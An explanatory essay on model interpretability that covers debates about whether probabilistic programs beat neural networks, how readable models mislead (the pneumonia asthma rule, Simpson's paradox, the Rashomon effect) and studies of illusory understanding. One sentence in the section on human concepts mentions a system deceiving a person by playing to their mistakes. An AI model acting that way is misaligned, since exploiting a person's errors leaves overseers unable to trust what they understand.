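The most careful criticism of the post concerned size. In a review, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes called the post's main point true and important but its title too strong. Byrnes imagines that a probabilistic program needs M unnamed parameters to solve some problem, while deep learning needs N, and thinks it plausible that M is often much smaller than N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic program is obviously more interpretable. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, it may still be more interpretable in some technical sense, but people can't understand either model. Byrnes would have preferred a title like "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too".

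Whether M is much smaller depends on the problem. One participant in the discussion expected flexible probabilistic programs to need about as many parameters as neural networks, except in two cases. In the first, people already understand the process well enough to restrict the model heavily, as in a physics experiment. In the second, the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all there is to extract. Neither case covers a task such as predicting ordinary written language.

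Accurate names would not make a very large model easy to understand either. A commenter imagined converting a large network into a Bayes net with a billion nodes, each with an accurate description a few paragraphs long. The nodes would be almost perfectly grounded, but the whole net would still overwhelm any reader. The commenter guessed that if it takes 1,000 steps to understand large models well enough to trust them with critical decisions, the conversion would account for between one and five of them. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is sound, because a person who understands every node may still be unable to predict what a billion of them will do together.

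These replies make the title of Wentworth's post hard to defend, at least for the small models people usually mean when they call causal diagrams interpretable. The renaming argument is easier to defend. A part's name is only as reliable as the work that connected the part to the world. The name "rain" is usually reliable for a value from a gauge, where it records how someone built the system. If a computer learned the node, the name is a guess that still needs testing, whether the node belongs to a Bayes net or a neural network.

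### The green-pixel tree detector

The difference between following a model and grounding its parts led to a dispute about a hypothetical tree detector, written by hand, that looks for green pixels. The commenter who proposed the example called the program interpretable but not robust. Anyone who reads it can tell in advance that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter, and that changing a single pixel will make little or no difference to its answer. The commenter thinks interpretability is for debugging and verification, so what matters is being able to see why a program might be wrong.

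Wentworth called the same program not interpretable. People interpret it as a tree detector, which is false because the thing inside the program does not reliably track trees. Anyone who relies on that interpretation will sooner or later get hurt. He then qualified his claim, saying that the program is at least not interpretable *as* a representation of trees.

Most of the disagreement disappears with this qualification. The program is easy to interpret as a detector of green but impossible to interpret correctly as a detector of trees. Both sides can accept this and differ only about which fact the word "interpretable" should describe. The commenter's usage seems better for comparing understanding with accuracy. If a model counts as interpretable only when its parts track what people think they track, then some mistakes about the world make a model uninterpretable by definition, which rules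 out asking whether people can fully understand a model that is wrong in this way. The program also shows why traceability matters for grounding, since people can discover that the name "tree detector" is wrong by reading the code.

The commenter also defended the program's limits, arguing that every system fails under some conditions and that a detector that works only in daylight is perfectly usable if its owner knows to switch it off at night. The limits of a deep network are partly hidden in its training data. Some species of tree may hardly appear there, and if the network fails to recognize a particular sequoia as a tree, its owner may be unable to find out why. The commenter had run into a milder version of this problem when training a fairly simple network to imitate a physical system. Ensuring that the output would change smoothly and always in the same direction, even in regions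 without data, was trivial with a linear model but took considerable effort with a complex enough network.

Good grounding does not make a model accurate either. In the mistyped flu equation, the entry for "vaccinated" might come from vaccination records and be right for every patient, but the equation would still give it the wrong sign.

### Close to reality or close to a person's concepts

Another problem with Wentworth's usage is that a part can match the world without matching anything in the mind of the person looking at it. A commenter illustrated this with a sketch that had separate points for a real tree, the English word "tree" and a program's idea of a tree. Wentworth's post was mostly about how hard it is to connect words with real trees, but the commenter cared about how far the program's idea was from their own. Even if the program's idea were at least as close to real trees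 as the commenter's hazy one, that would not help the commenter understand the program.

This is a measure of comprehensibility, so it depends on the person. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) takes a similar view of language models and proposes inventing words for concepts that models have and people lack. For example, a model's standard for a good answer might match a person's except that it also rates longer answers higher. If the person had a word for the model's sense of "good", they could ask for answers that are good in that sense but short.

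A system's concepts can also match a person's but not reality. The system may be deceiving the person by playing to their mistakes, as the commenter expected, but it may also have learned the same mistakes innocently. For example, a program that learned from old books might group whales with fish, as many readers of those books did. Those readers would find the category natural, though neither the program nor its makers had deceived them. A model that shares a person's errors is easy for that person to understand, but the person will have trouble noticing what is wrong with it.

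### Is every interpretable model too simple to be useful?

In the same discussion, the essayist Gwern proposed the maxim, "Any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful." Gwern added a corollary that any model which appears both useful and interpretable is uninterpretable. The maxim resembles Valéry's remark about simple statements, though Gwern objects that simple models are useless rather than untrue. The corollary fits Wentworth's argument about why a model might look more interpretable than it is.

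Taken literally, the maxim is false. A clinic can use a four-parameter flu equation. *How transparency changed over time* reports that an entry in a 2018 competition to predict credit risk was competitively accurate with a model that people could understand, because it only added up separate contributions in two layers. Byrnes called the maxim an exaggeration and mentioned a handwriting recogniser that Brenden Lake and colleagues published in 2015. It represents a written character as a small program that produces it, and its designers chose the building blocks so that people could understand the result.

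A researcher who works on probabilistic programming offered larger counterexamples: the Unity game engine, which models the physical world for games; Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates the spread of epidemics around the world. All three are useful. The researcher admitted that they may be too complex for any single person to understand, which makes them awkward counterexamples if "interpretable" means that one person can grasp the whole. But people designed their parts and can examine them separately. An epidemiologist can check how GLEAMviz handles air travel without understanding the rest of it. These models therefore undermine the maxim's assumption that a model has to be simple for people to interpret it.

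They don't show that a computer could learn such a model from data, or that the approach would extend to everything people want models to do. Byrnes therefore suggested a weaker maxim, that any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be sufficient for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (Byrnes, 2025) supports this with the example that tyres are usually black. Programmers who wrote such facts into a general AI's source code would have to add that some tyres are other colours, that muddy tyres don't look black, and so on for everything else in the world, until the code was so long that it was practically inscrutable.

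*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) makes the same point about learned models. It argues that language models are hard to understand because of their subject matter, not because they consist of huge blocks of numbers, as many people think. A model that predicts all kinds of human writing as well as GPT-4, a language model from 2023, has to encode a great deal about the world, so the essay predicts that any such model would be hard to read at first, whatever its parts were. A readable model that predicts text equally well would refute this forecast. The probabilistic programming researcher expected the answer to vary by domain. In that researcher's view, requiring readable structure might make a system worse at picking up fine visual patterns, but perhaps not at learning how the parts of a chair fit together.

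The essay's phrase "at first" allows for later understanding. Its example is the astronomer Tycho Brahe, whose vast tables of observations might have looked inscrutable in 1600. Johannes Kepler used them to find the laws of planetary motion, which are short and fit the planets closely. Orbits happened to have a simple pattern, which meets Box's condition that important aspects of the truth be simple. Parts of what a language model has learned may have similar patterns, but the colours of tyres probably do not follow from any law as short as Kepler's.

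## Why can a model that is easy to grasp describe the world badly?

Kepler's laws are short because planets move in a simple way, but people can fit an equally short and readable formula to something that isn't simple. The formula may have the wrong shape, leave out an important cause, or be only one of many that fit equally well. It may also partly describe what people were doing when the data were collected. Some of these errors make predictions worse, while others don't affect predictions and do harm only when someone acts on the model.

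### A straight line where the risk curves

The flu equation multiplies temperature by a single number, b₁, so every extra degree changes the score by the same amount and in the same direction. Real risks often don't follow this pattern. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues studied deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia, using a model whose terms could curve. Risk was low for body temperatures between 36°C and 40°C, somewhat higher below 36°C and much higher above 40.5°C. A straight line cannot rise at both ends, so if it slopes upwards, it gives the lowest risk to patients with dangerously low temperatures.

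A straight-line dependence on age is also easy to grasp, but Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, knows of no model in healthcare or criminal justice for which it is appropriate. The risk that someone will reoffend, for example, falls with age and then levels off.

In the pneumonia data, the risk of death was flat from age 18 to 50, rose slowly until 66, and then rose quickly before levelling off in the late eighties. Caruana and colleagues measured each input's contribution on a scale where one point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. Age contributed −0.27 for patients under 50, zero at 70 and +0.35 at 86. Most patients were between 60 and 90, so a straight line fitted to the data would mostly reflect those ages. A line through the values at 70 and 86 would give a 20-year-old −1.09 instead of −0.27, which would cut their predicted odds of dying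 by more than half.

A model can also be wrong because it adds up separate terms. Among pneumonia patients without cancer, risk rose with age, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest. A model that adds one effect for age and another for cancer cannot represent this, whatever curve it uses for age.

Standard statistical checks often miss such problems. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) describes simulated data with seven input variables and a controlled amount of curvature. The usual tests of fit did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. Plotting the model's errors may not help much either. Breiman recalls that William Cleveland, one of the founders of that technique, admitted in 1993 that it could not uncover a bad fit in more than four or five dimensions.

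Testing predictions on new cases works better, because a wrong shape gives wrong answers for ordinary patients. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared logistic regression, which gives each input a straight line, with generalised additive models (GAMs), which give each input its own curve:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … 

Accuracy here means AUC, which for deaths is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of intensive-care records, logistic regression scored 0.793 and a generalized additive model (GAM) scored 0.834. The average gap over ten datasets was smaller, with logistic regression at 0.853 and GAMs at 0.866.

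A GAM is still readable, since people can look at each curve and add up the contributions. So only some readable models are limited to rigid lines. Flexible curves, however, can follow chance patterns in the data. In the pneumonia model, for example, predicted risk fell after age 100, which Caruana and colleagues attribute mainly to the very small number of patients that old.

### A missing cause that reverses the sign

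A numerical example makes it easier to see Lipton's point that vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu. In a hypothetical town with 1,000 young people and 1,000 old people, the old are more likely to get vaccinated and more likely to catch flu.

| | Vaccinated people who fall ill | Unvaccinated people who fall ill |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Old | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
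| Everyone | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

The vaccine halves the risk in both age groups. But suppose a statistician has only two columns, one for vaccination and one for illness. The best model they can fit is

chance of flu = 5.6% + 2.6% × vaccinated

This time the computer has estimated the sign correctly from the data, and nobody has mistyped it. Anyone can see that, in the model, vaccination adds 2.6 percentage points to the risk.

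The reversal happens because the two overall figures are averages that weight the age groups differently. Old people make up 80% of the vaccinated, so the vaccinated average is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%. They make up only 20% of the unvaccinated, whose average is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%. Comparing the two averages therefore mostly compares old people with young people. Statisticians call a common cause like age a confounder, and a reversal like this one Simpson's paradox.

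Suppose the town's health officer uses the model to choose a policy. The model predicts that 5.6% of people would fall ill if nobody had the vaccine and 8.2% if everybody did, an increase of almost half. Based on these figures, the officer should cancel the programme. In fact, vaccinating everybody would halve illness. With nobody vaccinated, 2% of the young and 20% of the old would fall ill, which is 11% of the town. With everybody vaccinated, the figures would be 1% and 10%, or 5.5% of the town.

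In Pearl's notation, P(ill | vaccinated) is 8.2%, but P(ill | do(vaccinated)) is 5.5%. Calculating the second figure from the table requires assuming that only age affects both who gets vaccinated and who falls ill. If frail people of every age were also more likely to get vaccinated, the table would still understate the benefit.

Simplicity isn't to blame here, because an almost equally short formula gets everything right:

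chance of flu = 2% × (10 if old) × (½ if vaccinated)

A complex model would have made the same error. A neural network given only the vaccination column would also learn 8.2% and 5.6%, because those are the correct averages. It could do better only with other inputs that indicated people's ages, such as the number of prescriptions they collect.

The first formula's predictions are also correct as far as they go. An insurer who knows only that a resident is vaccinated should expect an 8.2% chance of flu. Leaving out age makes the predictions less accurate, since the model gives the same 8.2% to a young person whose risk is 1% and an old person whose risk is 10%. But the wrong sign doesn't reduce accuracy, and changing it to a minus would make the predictions worse.

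Real datasets rarely come with a list of the variables they lack. Caruana and colleagues warn that their readable models are still based on correlation, and that some curves would change if someone retrained the model with other inputs added or removed. A reader can understand all of the first flu formula without seeing any sign that age matters.

### Many models that fit equally well

A model that fits the data closely may have rivals that fit just as closely. When Breiman was writing, statisticians commonly assumed that nature produces the data by some equation, estimated the equation's parameters and drew conclusions from them. Breiman criticised this practice because such conclusions are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". They may be wrong if the equation imitates nature poorly.

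Breiman gives the example of a study of whether a university discriminated by gender in setting salaries. A statistician fitted a linear equation with gender and 25 measures of academic performance as inputs. The weight on gender was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objects that they focused on the equation before settling whether the data could answer the question. He doesn't argue that there was no discrimination.

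A better fit might not have settled the matter either. Breiman named the Rashomon effect after a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but give very different accounts of what happened. In statistics, it means that many different models of the same kind have about the same error. Suppose there are 30 possible inputs and a statistician wants the best linear equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 sets of five to choose from, and often many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman illustrates this with three equations:

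y = 2.1 + 3.8x₃ − 0.6x₈ + 83.2x₁₂ − 2.1x₁₇ + 3.2x₂₇

y = −8.9 + 4.6x₅ + 0.01x₆ + 12.0x₁₅ + 17.5x₂₁ + 0.2x₂₂

y = −76.7 + 9.3x₂ + 22.0x₇ − 13.2x₈ + 3.4x₁₁ + 7.2x₂₈

Only x₈ appears in more than one of the equations. Each equation is easy to read, but someone who saw only the first would think completely different variables were important than someone who saw only the second.

The weights in a simple model can mislead readers about which variables matter most. Breiman fitted a logistic regression to data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 facts about each patient. Variables 7 and 11 had the largest standardised weights, so they appeared to be the most important. But a logistic regression using only those two got 22.9% of cases wrong, while predicting that every patient would survive gets only 20.6% wrong. A logistic regression using only variable 12 got 15.7% wrong.

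Variable 12 was closely correlated with variable 17, so a model that included one gained little from adding the other. Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron had earlier redrawn the data at random 500 times and repeated the selection of variables each time. None of the four variables in the original published model was selected in more than 60% of the redrawn datasets. In a reply printed with Breiman's paper, Efron asked in what sense any of these variables is "important". The question is fair, because "important" could mean useful for prediction, hard to replace or a cause of death.

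GAMs have the same problem. Chang and colleagues trained several on records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the data behind the dispute over COMPAS. One GAM showed almost no effect of race on the risk of reoffending, and another showed a strong one. Their AUCs were 0.745 and 0.743, a difference far smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The first GAM came from a method that favours a few strong inputs, so it may have captured the influence of race through variables correlated with it. Chang and colleagues advise against believing this GAM just because it scored slightly higher.

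Different complex models can fit the same data about equally well, just as different simple models can. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, each time from different random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on new cases. Because people can't read a network's weights, they are less tempted to draw conclusions from them than from a simple model.

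A scientist who wants to learn about causes often cannot identify the true model from fit alone, but can also use other evidence, such as experiments or what is already known about the subject. The statistician David Cox, who also replied to Breiman, wanted models to connect with background knowledge and did not regard fit as the main basis for choosing one. He thought Breiman took a "rather defeatist attitude" to describing underlying processes.

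Rudin also suggests looking at many models instead of relying on one. Computers can now list all the good models of some simple kinds, and Rudin's group has developed a method that measures how much each variable matters across many good models and many resampled versions of the data. A variable that matters in nearly all of them is a better candidate for a cause than one that matters in the single best model. But the models can still mislead when they all agree, because they all learn from the same records.

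### When the data record what doctors did

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Home treatment is cheaper and can be safer for low-risk patients, because hospitals expose them to other infections. The researchers had records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, with 46 facts about each, including age, other illnesses and the results of blood tests and X-rays. About 11% of the patients had died.

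Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used 9,847 of these patients to build models with eight methods and the other 4,352 to test them. For each model, they measured how many of the patients predicted to survive had died. Over the range they examined, the eight error rates were all within 1% of each other. The models differed more in how many variables and parameters they used.

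According to Caruana and colleagues, one of the methods, which searched for if-then rules, found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have deprived asthmatics of the care that kept them alive.

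Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many asthmatics went to intensive care or what happened to those who did not. The explanation therefore rests partly on medical knowledge, though it is hard to think of a more plausible one.

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), who built the rule learner, pointed out in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that the records covered only hospital patients. Any model built from them had to assume that patients with a low risk of dying in hospital would do just as well at home. The team planned to check this assumption on a second set of data that included people treated at home.

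Their test on held-back patients could not check it. In one version, which counted a wrong "low risk" label as 30 times worse than a wrong "high risk" label, the rules labelled 1,521 test patients low risk, and 15 of them died. This 1% death rate is what the clinicians had asked for, but all 1,521 patients had received hospital care, so it does not directly measure what would have happened to them at home.

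Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression on these records. Caruana and colleagues write that the networks had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern too. They had to infer this because nobody could read the networks, but the inference was safe because the pattern helps any model predict these deaths.

The researchers could have corrected the error about asthma, for example by retraining the networks without the asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they couldn't know what else needed correcting. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care, a network might recommend sending them home. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model also treated asthma as protective, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

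Caruana and colleagues modeled the same records again in 2015, using a GAM with a curve for each of the 46 inputs and ten extra terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The GAM also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. A doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it by hand. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower the predictions overall.

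The model also showed lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the researchers in the 1990s had not recognised as a problem. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive treatment. So a readable model can help doctors find and remove dangerous errors. But they need to know enough medicine to find a pattern suspicious, and they may overlook one even when the model shows it clearly. An error that matches their expectations would be even harder to notice.

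Repairing the model also takes judgment. The records cannot show how dangerous pneumonia is for asthmatics who stay at home, so an expert who redraws the asthma term has to estimate the risk. Retraining the model without the asthma column might not even remove the pattern, because other entries that are common in asthmatics, such as wheezing, could take over some of the column's effect.

Other curves may also reflect medical practice. In the intensive-care records, Chang and colleagues found that the risk of death dipped when systolic blood pressure reached about 175, 200 and 225. They think doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds. But when they generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the same kind of GAM still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225, so some of the apparent thresholds may come from the method.

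The evidence was firmer for a sharp drop in risk at 332 on a measure of how well oxygen passes into the blood. Staff usually did not take this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, which was 332. A reader who thought the curve described physiology would conclude that 332 is remarkably healthy.

### Errors that appear only when someone acts

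Testing a model on new patients can reveal a straight line that should be a curve, because the line gives the wrong risks for patients under their existing care. The test will not reveal the problem with the asthma rule if the asthmatics in it also went to intensive care. Cox made a related distinction in the reply to Breiman, accepting that a black box may be the best choice for some short-term forecasts, where conditions stay much the same. But people often want to predict what will happen under different conditions, such as how many cancers would be avoided if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Cox thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the process.

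Acting on a model sometimes reveals its error. Lipton notes that if a hospital used the asthma model to decide who needs urgent care, asthmatics would get less treatment and the model would stop being valid. More patients whom it had rated as safe would die, and its measured accuracy would fall. The hospital could find the mistake from that fall, but only after the deaths had occurred.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a case without even this warning. A hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and decides to treat only the patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better outlook. The model is simple and its predictions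 are right. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 60 survive for six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without it. Before the change, patients with fast tumours are treated, and the model's AUC is 0.60. Afterwards they are not treated, and 20 more of them die within six months, but the AUC rises to 0.71, so the model appears to have improved.

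Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified setting, where doctors had previously treated everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. In their simulations, it happened even without extreme treatment effects. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works inside, so a neural network that sorted patients the same way would do the same harm.

Such an error can also remove the evidence that would correct it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) imagines a hospital that refuses ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. If the model puts stem-cell transplant recipients below that threshold, none of them will get ECMO. Their survival may then get worse, and the hospital's records will not show whether ECMO later improves enough to save them.

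A model can also become less accurate because it is useful. If doctors use it to find high-risk patients and then treat them successfully, many of the deaths it predicted will not occur. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 30% of patients given a 30% risk have it. In the setting that Van Amsterdam and colleagues study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it cannot have changed anyone's outcome, so it was no use for deciding whom to treat.

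## Does the feeling of understanding track the truth?

Doctors could catch the asthma error because it clashed with what they knew about asthma. When a model fits a reader's expectations, it seems to make sense, and the reader may take that feeling as a sign that the model is right. Psychologists have used household objects and made-up diseases to test how far people can trust this feeling, and computer scientists have since run similar tests with trained models.

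### Explaining a zipper

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people overrate their understanding of everyday devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. Next, they tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

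Ylikoski (2009) reports in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that participants re-rated their original knowledge after each stage of the study, and that their ratings fell sharply. Many were shocked by how little they knew. The sample was only 16 Yale students, according to the encyclopedia entry *Illusion of explanatory depth*, but later studies found the same effect in experts and children.

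People are much better at judging how well they know national capitals, film plots or recipes than how well they understand mechanisms, so ordinary boastfulness doesn't explain the error. Keil suggested several reasons why mechanisms are different. Someone looking at a zipper can work out much of what it does, and may mistake what they see for something they already knew. Knowing that brakes stop a car can also feel like knowing how the brake lines and pads stop it. And people rarely have to explain mechanisms, so they seldom find out that they can't.

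*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may also answer an easier question than the one they were asked. Someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, a doctor who can calculate a patient's score from the flu equation may feel that they understand flu when they only understand how to use the equation.

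*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three studies of why people rate their knowledge of something lower after trying to explain it. After trying to explain how a zipper works, people also reported knowing less about how snow forms. At least part of the drop therefore seems to be a general loss of confidence, whereas researchers had long assumed that it came from finding gaps in one's knowledge of the item explained. A lower rating for one item doesn't prove that the person found such a gap. Overrating one's knowledge of zippers also doesn't mean having false beliefs about them, since an explanation can be correct but incomplete.

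### One disease or two

Preferring simple explanations can lead people to a wrong answer. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, told students about an alien with two symptoms. One disease always caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one each. When students had to pick the most satisfying explanation without further information, 96% chose the single disease.

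That choice is reasonable. If each disease affects one alien in ten, independently of the others, then one in ten has the single disease but only one in a hundred has both of the others. Lombrozo therefore gave 144 students the number of aliens, out of 750, who had each disease. In the most lopsided of eight versions, 50 had the disease that caused both symptoms, and 610 and 620 had the other two:

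P(single disease) = 50/750 ≈ 7%

P(both other diseases) = 610/750 × 620/750 ≈ 67%

Even when the two-disease explanation was ten times as probable as the single-disease one, more than a third of the students chose the single disease. Only 18 students saw each version, so the exact share is uncertain. Across all eight versions, students took the probabilities into account, but they behaved as if a single cause had started out about four times as likely as a pair (with a margin of error from 2.3 to 6). The two explanations were therefore equally popular only when the pair was about four times as probable.

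Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be why some students chose the less probable explanation. In a separate problem, 69% of the students correctly calculated the probability of two things both being true, but they were not significantly more likely than the rest to choose the two diseases. About half of all students said they had decided by probability, including some who had picked the less probable explanation.

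Lombrozo had asked which explanation was most satisfying, but a student might find an explanation satisfying without believing it. Another experiment came closer to measuring belief. In it, 108 students saw pictures of individual aliens instead of totals, chose an explanation, and then estimated how common each disease was. Students who chose a simple but unlikely explanation tended to overestimate how common its cause was. Liking the explanation had apparently affected what they thought they had seen.

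People can overcome the preference for simpler explanations, as they did in Lombrozo's last experiment when the information unambiguously favoured the complex one. David Lagnado had earlier told 20 computer science graduate students explicitly how probable the pair of diseases was, and none preferred the single disease when it was less likely. However, each student saw several versions of the problem, which made the experiment's purpose fairly obvious.

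People also don't prefer simplicity in every case. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a test of 544 adults, who strongly preferred one cause to two when there were two separate effects to explain, but only modestly when there was one effect that either explanation could fully account for. The preference reversed with a third arrangement of causes. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, point out that simple explanations are usually more probable before anyone looks at the data, but often fit the data less well. Preferring the simple explanation is therefore a sensible starting guess, but it is a mistake to keep preferring it once the evidence favors a more complex one.

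### Watching a model price an apartment

Unlike the experiments above, those in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used trained models. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the first, which had 1,250 participants, some people saw a model that used two facts about each apartment, its floor area and number of bathrooms, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group could see the model's linear equation and weights, while the other half saw a black box. A further group had no model.

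Everyone saw the same apartments, with all eight facts listed. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions matched, with one exception among the test cases. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the model looked, not how accurate it was.

Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the true price each time, and then moved on to twelve new ones. For each of these they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. If m is the model's prediction, g the participant's guess at it, e the participant's own estimate and a the actual price, the researchers could measure three things:

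simulation error = |m − g|

deviation from the model = |m − e|

error about the price = |a − e|

Simulation error shows how well people understand the model, and the last measure shows how well they use it to judge the world. As the researchers had expected, people who saw the two-input equation had the lowest simulation error, while those who saw the eight-input equation were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, even though they had the most information about it. But the two-input group followed the model's predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to copy the model, which was more accurate than they were.

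The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large error by the model. The equation added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it gave far too high a price to a small apartment with many bathrooms. One of the two was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the equation stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people with the black box did, even though they could have spotted the problem in the equation. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the equation made larger errors about its actual price than those with the black box, and people without any model made the smallest errors.

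A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results. The researchers suspected that the equation was distracting people from the apartment itself, and two further experiments support this. When people estimated every price before they saw the model, those who later saw the equation corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the equation essentially disappeared.

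The first experiment also measured people's confidence in the model's predictions on a five-point scale. People with the two-input equation were a quarter of a point more confident than people with the eight-input black box, though both models made the same predictions on ordinary apartments. This could be a small example of people mistaking clarity for accuracy, but the second experiment found no significant difference in confidence. The evidence that people missed mistakes is much stronger than the evidence that clarity made them trust the model.

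The experiments show that people can understand a model better without becoming better at judging when it is wrong. The participants were members of the public paid a flat fee of a few dollars, so the results don't show that specialists would miss the same errors. The experiments also can't show whether models that people find clear tend to be less accurate, because they were designed to keep accuracy the same.

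A model's type may not even determine how well people understand it. Researchers tested people on models for two real policy problems. They asked participants to predict a model's output, name its most important input, and rate their own understanding. Black boxes could be as explainable by these measures as models usually called interpretable. One reason was that extra information about a model could confuse people, as the eight-input equation seems to have done.

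### Experts and scrambled charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each also got charts from one of two tools, one that drew the curves of a GAM and one that used SHAP to explain a model made of many decision trees.

The researchers had planted several problems in the data and added others through their questions. For 10% of the high earners, they had replaced the person's age with 38, the average, as careless analysts do when ages are missing. The same fault made an oxygen reading of 332 look healthy in the intensive-care records. Here, the replaced ages produced a sudden spike in predicted income at 38, which was plain to see on the chart.

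Only four of the 11 data scientists questioned the spike. One who did not was unsure why 38 mattered so much but concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, they identified 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as identifying one. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

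Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw genuine charts. The others saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. This resembles the situation Jacovi and Goldberg invented, in which explanations are unrelated to how the model works.

People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they were not responding only to the presence of a chart. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model just as ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated its readiness above neutral. One participant looking at scrambled charts described a married, college-educated person in a full-time job and decided that the high predicted income "makes actual sense". Only 2% to 6% of participants,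 depending on the chart, could accurately say what its scores meant.

People who were more confident that they understood the charts tended to answer more factual questions about them correctly. The correlation was 0.49, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People who used GAMs were more confident and more accurate than those who used SHAP.

People with more experience of machine learning were somewhat less confident that the explanations or the model were reasonable. People who read the charts more accurately were also less willing to put the model into use, while those who found the explanations reasonable were more willing. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so they are suggestive at best. They fit the idea that people can judge fairly well whether they can read a chart, but less well whether the chart describes the model or the model describes the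 world. Readers have some direct evidence of whether they can read a chart, such as getting stuck, but they have to check something outside the chart to judge the other two.

### A reason to stop looking

The philosopher Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argued that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to truth, even in science. People accept an explanation when it "feels right", and the feeling can be so comforting that they stop looking for others. Trout attributes this feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more predictable once people know it. The Greek physician Galen must have found it satisfying to trace melancholy to black bile, and alchemists presumably found their own theories satisfying too.

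Trout admits that the feeling of understanding has also accompanied excellent explanations. Darwin called natural selection a satisfactory explanation of the distribution and origin of species. The physicist Jean Perrin was struck that very different methods of measuring molecules gave the same numbers, and concluded that molecules almost certainly existed. His confidence was well founded, because errors in unrelated methods are unlikely to agree. Galen may have felt just as sure without any comparable check.

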